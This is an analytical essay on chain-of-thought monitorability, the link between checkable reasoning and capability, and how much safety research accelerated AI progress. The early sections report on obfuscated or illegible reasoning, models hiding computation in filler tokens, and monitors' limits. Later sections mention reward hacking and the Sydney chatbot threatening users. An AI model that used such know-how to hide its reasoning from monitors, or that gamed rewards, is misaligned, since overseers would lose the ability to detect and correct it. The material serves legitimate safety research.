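Safety researchers now value readable reasoning mainly because it helps them notice dangerous plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity".

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to detect dangerous actions. If an action is hard enough to require reasoning, the incriminating part has to appear in a form the monitor can read, but the rest may be incomplete. The paper measures what a person can read, which is a lower bound on what a monitor can understand, since a model acting as the monitor might understand more.

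Some models trained on results write reasoning that people struggle to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that the Chinese models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. R1 did this even though its training rewarded keeping to one language. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible, so training on results does not always make reasoning hard to read.

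Part of R1's bad result may have come from its hosting service. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with the same science questions and code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Claims about how training affects readability therefore need testing on more than one deployment of a model.

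A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that includes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private language, since it repeats words for no apparent purpose, and suggests that the model drifted away from normal English because nothing rewarded it for staying close. If so, restoring legibility might reduce accuracy only slightly, but the loss would be larger if the odd words do help the model reason.

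Rewards can also make reasoning less informative without making it look strange. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that this can happen even when training grades only a model's outputs, because habits learned for the output can spread to the reasoning, and it offers two mitigations. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. Leaving the chain of thought out of grading is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

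*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that models were much worse at following instructions about how to reason than instructions about their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, complied only 5% of the time when told to avoid a certain word while reasoning about genetics. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this weakness as good news for oversight, because a model that can't easily control its reasoning will find it harder to hide something in it. But the result concerns deliberate control, and training can also make reasoning unreadable without any intention to hide it.

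Researchers have proposed ways to track these changes from one model to the next. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that developers should assess how well weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, since weaker models may serve as its monitors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring depends on and asks developers to publish an indicator for each. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators deteriorate together, the earliest failure in the chain shows where monitoring broke down.

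## Why checkable reasoning tends to be more capable

Several methods that made reasoning easier to check also raised accuracy, although training for legibility alone lowered it. The case for a real link between checkability and accuracy rests on three premises. Writing out steps lets a model compute more, judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and reasoning that can be inspected can be corrected by people, by programs or against sources. Good evidence supports each premise, but none strictly requires that a person can follow the reasoning.

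### Written steps let a model compute in sequence

Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new word fragment. One pass therefore allows only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the question is. Each fragment the model writes becomes input to another pass, which can build on the last one.

Suppose the task is to find the final order of five cups in a row after 100 listed rearrangements. Someone who writes down the new order after each rearrangement has 100 easy steps. A network that answers immediately has to combine all 100 rearrangements within a few dozen layers.

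In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth cannot answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most researchers believe. A single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. Both tasks are at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow slowly with the input.

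When a model writes out its steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four are enough for the equations. As in ordinary working, the model carries out one operation, copies the rest of the expression and repeats.

Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on these tasks and two others. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost always right, while models trained to answer directly, some of them deeper, mostly scored below 60%. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed above 95% even when 30% of the worked solutions used in training had a missing step and a wrong symbol.

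*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the number of steps matters too. The table gives its results for an input of length n, with the approximate number of steps when n is 1,000.

| Written steps | When n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Little more; it still cannot tell whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
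| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Also anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the first two rows again depend on standard assumptions about complexity classes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, proving that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can if it writes T steps. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on steps can carry out any computation.

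These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and some assume a simplified form of the network. They don't show that training will find those weights. Feng and colleagues' experiments partly address this, but only for small tasks with plenty of worked solutions in training.

### Small steps stay close to the training data

Serial computation doesn't explain why reasoning helps with questions that need very little of it. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia articles about countries name the capital, and articles about cities describe the climate, but few articles about countries describe the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two facts it has seen many times.

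In general, suppose a model has often seen A together with B, and B together with C, but never A together with C. If A affects C only through B, the model can estimate the missing link by going through B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum covers every possible value of B. For example, if A makes B 90% likely, and C has a probability of 80% with B and 10% without it, then C has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A model that has never seen A with C, and that doesn't reason through B, tends to fall back on how common C is overall.

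Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through intermediate variables gives less biased estimates when the variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They then trained small language models on data from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training example contained a cluster of variables, and certain pairs never appeared together.

When the clusters matched the true connections, reasoning through other variables gave much better estimates for the unseen pairs. It gave no substantial benefit when each example showed nearly all the variables, or when the clusters didn't match the connections. Reasoning through irrelevant variables didn't help either. Direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that often appeared together in training.

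Locality also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained only on local clusters that reasoned step by step learned the relationships with less than a third of the training that a direct model needed, even though the direct model was trained on the relevant pairs together.

This is the better argument for reasoning steps in ordinary language, because language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote for one another. But the experiments used simple artificial worlds, and further training can give a model practice with other kinds of text.

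### Meaningless text can help too

If written steps help only by adding computation, their content may not matter. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, known as filler tokens. One task was to say whether a list of two-digit codes contains three whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. The list 05, 75, 22, 13 does, because the last three codes give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

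A small transformer learned to solve this task perfectly when it could write dots before answering. Without the dots, it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. The dots carry no information, but each one gives the network another position for calculations, such as adding one pair of codes.

Teaching the model to use filler was hard. It needed training examples that split the problem into independent sums. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, were not enough. Commercial models from 2023 did not do better on standard tests when given filler.

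By 2026, some large models benefited from filler without being trained to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models short systems of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On a simpler task, adding a remembered fact to a number, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 54% to 72%.

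A reader of the output would see only dots or a count from 1 upwards, but Brauer and colleagues recovered the middle value of the equations (da in the example) from DeepSeek-V3's internal state about 82% of the time. A researcher with access to the network could therefore detect computation that the output didn't show, at least on tasks with a single number to look for.

Filler tokens can help only to a limited extent because the dots are fixed in advance, so none can record a result for a later pass to read. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens remains inside TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to any replacement that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. On tasks that need long sequences of dependent steps, such a replacement lowers accuracy to what a single pass could achieve, however the model was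 trained.

One experiment used a version of the cup problem with 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved it at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When that text was erased, they did no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

Erasing the chain of thought lowered open models' accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its word fragments lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. These results are weaker evidence that the reasoning itself matters, because a finished chain often states the answer, and shuffling the sentences leaves that answer intact.

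On long serial problems, the text has to carry information, but the proofs don't require it to be readable by people, and a private code would work just as well. He and colleagues make the same point about their own theorems. The case for readable steps therefore depends mostly on the model's familiarity with ordinary language. R1 performed slightly worse when kept to one language, which suggests that reinforcement learning may gradually remove this advantage.

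### How a verifier turns attempts into better answers

The second premise concerns judging. Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p. A verifier accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a generator solves a problem 20% of the time, 100 attempts give on average 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) accepts 18 of the 20. If it also accepts 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1), it lets through 8 of them, and 18 of the 26 accepted answers are right, or 69%. If it accepts 50% of wrong answers (f = 0.5), it lets through 40, and only 18 of the 58 accepted answers are right, or 31%.

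Filtering answers with a verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the odds don't change.

| Solve rate p | Right answers accepted t | Wrong answers accepted f | Accepted answers that are right |
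|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 1.1% | 81% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

The third row uses the acceptance rates of NVIDIA's panel of proof judges. The panel rejected most of the correct proofs, but it accepted so few incorrect ones that its approval was stronger evidence of a correct proof than approval from the verifier in the first row. The last two rows show why hard problems need very strict checking. When only one attempt in a hundred is right, a verifier that is wrong 10% of the time accepts about eleven bad answers for every good one.

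A developer can show users only the accepted answers or train the generator on them. In the first row, the training data would be 69% correct instead of 20%. Under this formula, making the reasoning readable to people helps only if it raises t or lowers f. It may do so when a person does the judging or when a model judges better by checking each step.

### Where models judge no better than they answer

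The formula assumes that t is well above f, and research since late 2024 has found many cases in which it isn't. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models generate 128 answers to each question, judge their own answers and keep the ones they rated well. They define the generation-verification gap as the resulting improvement:

gap = average quality of the kept answers − average quality of all the answers

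The verifiers in the first two rows of the table have gaps of 49 and 11 percentage points. Real gaps were usually much smaller. On school-level word problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one with nearly every method of judging. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with training compute under some methods.

The gap was almost zero on factual questions. A 72-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% of Natural Questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and that judging its own answer adds no information.

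The Sudoku results were more surprising because a finished grid is simple to check, yet only the largest model in one family benefited from checking. Its accuracy on small 4 × 4 puzzles rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at about 2%. A task can be easy to check in principle and still require a skill that the model lacks.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they had seen the fact often enough to produce it. When they then trained on something else, they retained the ability to recognise the answer better than the ability to produce it.

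This result and the trivia result seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave models answers to judge, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model probably has more trouble rejecting its own mistakes, since they are answers it already found plausible.

GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for basketball scores from around 2013. When asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and 12% of those the researchers had altered. By the formula, accuracy would rise from 50% to 87% among the answers it accepted, assuming it judges its own errors as well as it judged the researchers' alterations.

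Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A verifier like this has a high f for errors that come from outdated information.

Shao and colleagues describe ordinary language models as having no generation-verification gap for mathematical proofs written in words, because models trained on final answers often approved proofs with obvious flaws. Training a verifier on experts' scores created a gap. Song and colleagues found across models that a given verifier's gap shrinks as the generator gets stronger and its errors become harder to detect, so the verifier needs further work to maintain the gap.

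Some tasks have no exact standard to check against. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging is especially easy compared with producing in creative work, where an output has to be both good and new. But the judge can only estimate quality, so selecting outputs by its estimates raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee the quality of any single one.

### Letting in correction from outside

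A model that learns only from its own judgement soon stops improving. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had generated and approved, the gap in quality between the approved answers and all the answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers also became somewhat less varied. Given many attempts at a question, the models became less likely to find a right answer, perhaps because they had rejected rare but correct ones.

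New information has to come from outside the model, and checkable output lets people or software supply it. People could label the first wrong step in a solution because the solution had separate steps, and they could compare WebGPT's claims with its sources because it quoted them. A proof checker can accept one finished subgoal while the others are still unproved. In each case, people or software can find which part is wrong, so that training or revision can address it.

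*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a small example of reasoning in a checkable form. The model writes one reasoning step per paragraph, identifies by number the step that went wrong, and tries again from there, keeping the sound steps before it. It would be harder to specify where to restart in a continuous block of text.

Strict output formats can also worsen reasoning, according to earlier findings cited in the same paper. Its method is to prompt for one thought at a time, instead of a complete structured solution, to try to avoid this problem. The legibility tax in prover-verifier games is a similar but larger loss in performance.

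The more serious difficulty is that correction doesn't always need a form that people can read. R1-Zero's reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and the format, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed every check although nobody had read it through. Jia and colleagues showed that, in theory, feedback on outcomes can replace feedback on steps, given enough suitable data. Readable steps are most useful where only a person can provide the correction, which is then only as good as that person's judgement.

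### Would any signal of correctness do as well?

A simpler explanation is that any information about which outputs are right can improve a model, whatever the reason for collecting it. On this view, process supervision and proof verifiers raised performance because they supplied such information, and readability was a side effect or a means of getting it.

To test this, it helps to look at cases in which readability and information about correctness came apart.

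| Change | New information about which answers are right? | Effect on readability or faithfulness | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards for R1-Zero | Yes | Reasoning became hard to read | Rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME |
| Final-answer rewards in OpenAI's prover experiments | Yes | Solutions became largely unintelligible | Rose from about 40% to 80% |
| Checkability training in the same experiments | Yes | Solutions stayed readable | Rose from about 40% to 60% |
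| Rewarding R1 for keeping to one language | No | Reasoning became more consistent | Fell slightly |
| Answering subquestions in separate contexts | No | Reasoning became more faithful | 81.8%, against 86.0% for a chain of thought |
| Asking GPT-4 to review its own answers | No | Added a written critique | Fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K |

In these six cases, accuracy rose when the change added information about correctness and fell when it only made the reasoning more readable or more faithful. The cases are included because they separate these two factors, which most experiments don't. They come from different models and can't settle the question, but they fit the simpler explanation well.

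Legibility still matters because a person who labels steps has to be able to read the reasoning, even though checking against an answer key doesn't require this. Where no key exists, legibility may be necessary to get any signal at all, and then the two explanations describe the same gain.

Safety benchmarks can also blur the distinction between safety and capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' results on standard benchmarks into a single capability score, then compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores, including those on TruthfulQA, closely tracked the capability score. A method that gives a model better information about what is true will therefore tend to raise both kinds of score. But these correlations across models can't show the effect of any one method.

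### How much of the gain is extra computation?

Most of these methods also use more computation, through longer reasoning, more attempts or additional checks. The verifier in the first row of the acceptance table approves 26% of answers, so it takes about four attempts and four checks to get one accepted answer. For the verifier in the last row, it takes about a hundred of each.

In some cases, much of the benefit of checkable reasoning comes from the extra computation. Filler tokens isolate this effect because they only add room to calculate, and they doubled DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on equations. At equal budgets, splitting ordinary questions among several models brought little or no improvement.

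Extra computation doesn't account for all of the improvement. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model beat a majority vote over the same solutions by 8.6 percentage points. Their outcome reward model also used extra computation to score the solutions, but it beat the majority vote by only 2.8 points.

The acceptance formula explains how a good verifier can correct errors that more attempts cannot. Suppose 20% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one. As the number of attempts grows, a majority vote becomes more likely to pick the wrong answer. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 18% of all attempts are accepted with the right answer and 3% with that wrong one, so a vote among the accepted answers favors the right answer.

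More computation can even make models less selective judges. When Davidson and colleagues had OpenAI's models reason for longer about facts, the models became more willing to accept both correct and incorrect statements, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

The objection also applies unevenly to the three premises. According to the expressivity results, written steps provide extra serial computation, so that premise is consistent with the rival explanation. The two differ only on whether the steps need to be readable, and the filler experiments support the rival explanation on that point.

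### Methods that failed and disappeared

The pattern might also come from the choice of examples. Developers have little reason to keep a safety method that makes their models less capable, and researchers may be slower to publish one. The methods left to use as examples would then seem to improve both safety and performance.

Even a modest filter on which results become known could produce a convincing pattern of gains. Suppose researchers try many methods whose true effects on accuracy follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five percentage points. If only the positive effects become known, the average known effect will be a gain of about four points.

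Ren, Basart and colleagues' results suggest one way such a filter could work. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, methods that raise capability will appear to improve safety, while methods that make a model safer but reduce its performance somewhat may appear to fail. Researchers who choose methods by these scores will unintentionally keep the ones that raise capability.

Researchers did publish failures, which is some evidence against a strong publication filter. OpenAI reported the legibility tax, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported losing accuracy with separate contexts, and DeepMind reported that GopherCite gave fewer truthful answers than Gopher on TruthfulQA. Nobody knows how many other attempts went unreported.

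This kind of filter can't explain away a well-controlled result. The small-scale comparison in which only the labels differed shows that step labels helped in that setting, however many other ideas failed. But the filter does weaken the general claim that checkable reasoning tends to be more capable, because establishing that would require the results of all the methods researchers tried, and those records don't exist.

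### What to expect where no one can check the answer

The explanations give similar predictions for mathematics, where programs and experts can judge the result, but different predictions for tasks such as choosing a transport plan whose effects will take decades to appear.

If writing out the reasoning helps because it allows more serial computation, it should still help when no one can grade the conclusion, since the network needs intermediate results either way. If the locality argument is also right, it should help most when a question connects familiar subjects that rarely appear together. Under either explanation, the text could still become hard to read if other training moves it away from ordinary language.

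If the gain comes from judging being easier than producing, it should shrink as t and f approach each other. A reviewer who can't tell a sound transport plan from a persuasive bad one will accept both equally often, so selection won't change the success rate. Training the generator against such a reviewer could make its plans worse through reward hacking. For matters of taste, a smaller gain should remain, because even an approximate judge raises average quality.

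The premise about outside correction is more promising. People who can't judge a whole plan may still be able to check a cost estimate, a citation or a piece of code within it. Checkable reasoning should help in proportion to how much the final result depends on such parts. It will do little to catch errors in how the parts fit together or considerations the plan leaves out.

The rival explanations are less encouraging. If only information about correctness matters, legible reasoning should not improve capability where nobody can supply that information. If extra computation is the main cause, longer reasoning may still help, but generating more attempts won't, except where the right answer is also the most common one. And if the known successes come from a larger set of trials whose failures are less well known, a new method for making reasoning legible should, on average, leave performance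 unchanged or reduce it.

Researchers can test these predictions now with Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching design, in which experts grade the results at the end. They would need to give readable and unreadable reasoning equal computation and commit to publishing the result for every method they try. If readable reasoning still performed better when supervisors could check only some of the parts, that would favour the argument from outside correction over its rivals.

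## Whether safety research deserves the credit

Even a method with a real safety motive may deserve little credit for a gain if people working only on performance would have found the same thing a few months later. Comparing dates helps to judge this, because each of the four methods closely resembles others that researchers developed simply to get better answers.

### How the dates compare

Two of these related methods date from late 2021. In October, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the GSM8K word problems, along with a verifier trained to recognise solutions with correct final answers. When the verifier chose among many attempts, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. In November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as long addition and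 predicting what a program will do.

| Method | Work with a stated safety motive | Related work done for performance |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022; Lightman and colleagues, May 2023 | Cobbe's verifier, October 2021; scratchpads, November 2021; chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 |
| Task splitting | Iterated amplification, October 2018; book summaries, September 2021 | Least-to-most prompting, May 2022 |
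| Quoted web sources | WebGPT, December 2021; GopherCite, March 2022 | REALM, February 2020; RAG, May 2020 |
| Self-critique | Saunders and colleagues, June 2022; Constitutional AI, December 2022 | SCoRe, September 2024; DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 |

Safety research has its weakest claim to credit for retrieval, because REALM and RAG had already improved answers by retrieving documents well over a year before WebGPT. WebGPT added quotations that people could check.

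Safety research has a somewhat stronger claim to credit for step rewards. Safety gave Lightman and colleagues an extra reason to pay for 800,000 human labels. But written reasoning and learned verifiers both existed a year before Uesato and colleagues made their comparison, and labelling steps was an obvious next move for anyone who wanted a better verifier. Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju worked on the 2021 verifier, WebGPT and the step-reward paper, so it makes little sense to divide the researchers into safety and performance camps.

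Safety researchers were clearly early to task splitting and self-critique, but there is less capability gain to credit them with. At equal cost, splitting ordinary questions among models raises scores by at most a few points, and the early critique papers mainly improved oversight and harmlessness. The large gains from self-correction came later, from teams that gave models outside information about which answers were right. We can't tell from dates alone how much those teams borrowed from the earlier work.

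### What o1 owes to step rewards

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its success made reasoning models a priority across the industry, so it would be important if process supervision contributed to o1.

The safety research and o1 certainly had people in common. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 includes five of the step-reward paper's ten authors. Four of them, Hunter Lightman, Kosaraju, Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, are among the 21 "foundational contributors", and Bowen Baker is listed further down. Jason Wei, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting to improve performance, is also a foundational contributor. Jonathan Uesato, who led DeepMind's comparison of step and outcome feedback, worked on o1's safety evaluations.

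Shared staff show that expertise carried over, but not that OpenAI used step rewards. Lightman's own account suggests that it did not. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at maths. The team had built several "bespoke systems" for this, but a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong", followed by a fresh attempt. Lightman did not say what the bespoke systems were, but if the process reward model was one of them, o1 succeeded by replacing it.

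The interview also offers evidence about motive. Lightman described those years as work on mathematical ability, while the step-reward paper also made a case for safety. Both descriptions can be true.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, so outside analysts have had to guess at it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* took o1 as the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and alignment. Nathan Lambert similarly assumed at first that OpenAI had rewarded each step in training and used a verifier to search over steps when the model answered.

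In December 2024 Lambert argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. In his account, OpenAI trained o1 on many problems with answers a program could check, such as maths and code with tests, and rewarded it for the outcome. When an answer was wrong, another language model might find where the reasoning had gone wrong and write a better next step for o1 to continue from. Lambert acknowledged that such corrections resemble process rewards, though they don't require judging every step. He thought OpenAI might have used true process rewards to create early examples, but not at scale.

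SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, also found that reinforcement learning had worked best where tasks had verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1 later showed that final-answer rewards are enough to produce a strong reasoning model. This makes Lambert's account plausible, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did.

### The "universal verifier" reports

A newer system reported in 2025 sounded closer to OpenAI's safety research. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, summarising an article in The Information, described a "universal verifier" that rated a model's responses during reinforcement learning, even for creative writing. OpenAI reportedly used it for the experimental model that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

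OpenAI staff have confirmed part of this. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people on the olympiad team, said that two abilities had contributed a lot to the result: grading outputs when there is no single right answer, and working on a problem for hours. She added that GPT-5 lacked these abilities. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* also describes general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal proof tools. The team's stated goal was to build AGI, and Alex Wei, another member, chose mathematics partly because people can agree on whether a proof is right.

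Any link between the universal verifier and prover-verifier games is conjecture, because no known public document connects them. OpenAI published the prover-verifier research in July 2024 as a way to make solutions easier for people to check. None of the olympiad team's three members had worked on it. Two researchers who had, Yining Chen and Nat McAleese, are listed as contributors to o1, but that does not show whether the methods are connected.

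People had made the same guess about o1. The day after its release, Weights & Biases' *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight?* suggested that the prover-verifier paper might contain the core of the new model. But the resemblance is slight. Training one model with another's judgements goes back at least to Constitutional AI, and the prover-verifier game lowered accuracy compared with training on answers alone, so it is an odd explanation for a large improvement in performance.

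The two kinds of verifier would also need different abilities. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately used a weak verifier so that the prover had to write solutions that were easy to follow. To raise performance on hard, open-ended tasks, a verifier needs to catch mistakes that the generator misses. Accounts of the universal verifier that circulated online described a model that researches an answer before grading it, with more computing power and information than the model that wrote the answer. If those accounts are right, OpenAI was trying to approximate a perfect judge and did not need solutions that a weaker judge could follow.

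### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

The biggest claims about safety research speeding up AI concern RLHF, which WebGPT, the book summariser and CriticGPT all used. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards more ambitious ideas such as iterated amplification. Those ideas also required a model to learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought was impractical.

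In 2023 Christiano defended this work against the charge that it had mainly hastened dangerous AI. Christiano argued that safety researchers are a small share of the field, that they aren't trying to speed it up, and that extra effort on the same problems brings diminishing returns. Their accidental contribution to capabilities should therefore be a small part of the total unless the details of a case show otherwise. Christiano roughly guessed that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. A 0.3% speedup over four years is about four days.

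A critic thought this estimate was far too low because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano replied that RLHF explained little of ChatGPT's success. The underlying model was much better than the original GPT-3, the chat interface was free and easy to use, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. They would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He expected that fine-tuning on good example conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

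Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the $10 billion figure than it first seemed. The critic was counting AI investment broadly, at $200 to $500 billion for 2023, though another participant thought this total inflated. Ten billion dollars would be 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of this size from ChatGPT as a whole. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and more companies would join the race.

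Christiano and the critic also disagreed about RLHF's share of the effect. The critic put it at half or more, which would attribute at least four to eight weeks to RLHF. If Christiano is right that imitation would have worked nearly as well, RLHF accounts for a small fraction of one to four weeks.

Reinforcement learning gave WebGPT only a small edge over imitation alone, which supports Christiano's view that the difference in typical answers is modest. However, a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023 and had apparently been trained without RLHF. That would be good evidence if it were certain, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself more than other models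 without RLHF did, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Safety researchers may have advanced capabilities more by building bigger models than by developing oversight methods. Christiano considered their involvement in training language models a more serious concern than RLHF. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the iterated amplification paper who later co-founded Anthropic, recalls that a safety team at OpenAI scaled up language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Christiano has rejected the claim that both GPT and RLHF were developed as alignment strategies. If Amodei's account is right, a safety motive helped produce far more capability than all four oversight methods together.

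### Does "it would have happened anyway" mean no effect?

One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF for safety made no difference if others would have developed the method anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a lot. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would have made no difference to AGI either, since someone would have done it for other purposes. The other half of the commenter's dilemma also fails, because a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

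If a safety team publishes a method two years before anyone else would have, and the method speeds up AI progress by 1%, then after two years progress is about one week ahead of where it would have been (1% of 104 weeks). The gain stops growing after that, because everyone would have had the method anyway. This effect of publishing early is much smaller than the method's full value.

The benefits also come earlier. In the same example, safety researchers gain two years to study how the method fails and to build on it. Christiano counted this as the main benefit of the RLHF work, but he conceded that debate and task splitting, the planned next steps, needed models about a hundred times larger than expected before they began to give interesting results. Some of the head start was therefore wasted, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something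 better suited to small models.

Jacob Hilton defended WebGPT by arguing that others would have done the work differently, rather than later. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton accepted that work on truthful models resembles ordinary capabilities research, which makes it more likely that someone else would do it. But Hilton thought a team interested only in capabilities would have focused much less on human feedback, and did not expect people outside the alignment community to take up the problem of negligent falsehoods soon.

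Later products give this argument some support. Commercial research agents search far more widely than WebGPT could, but their basic design includes nothing like its quote command, which let people check the answers. Developers evidently had their own reasons to build web search, but the checking feature needed someone who wanted it for its own sake.

Hilton's argument is weaker as a claim about capability. If feedback was the distinctive part of WebGPT, safety research deserves credit for what feedback added, but not for what browsing added on its own.

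### The case for seeking a negative alignment tax

Some researchers want to look deliberately for safety methods that raise performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* starts with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities work than those colleagues turned out to be.

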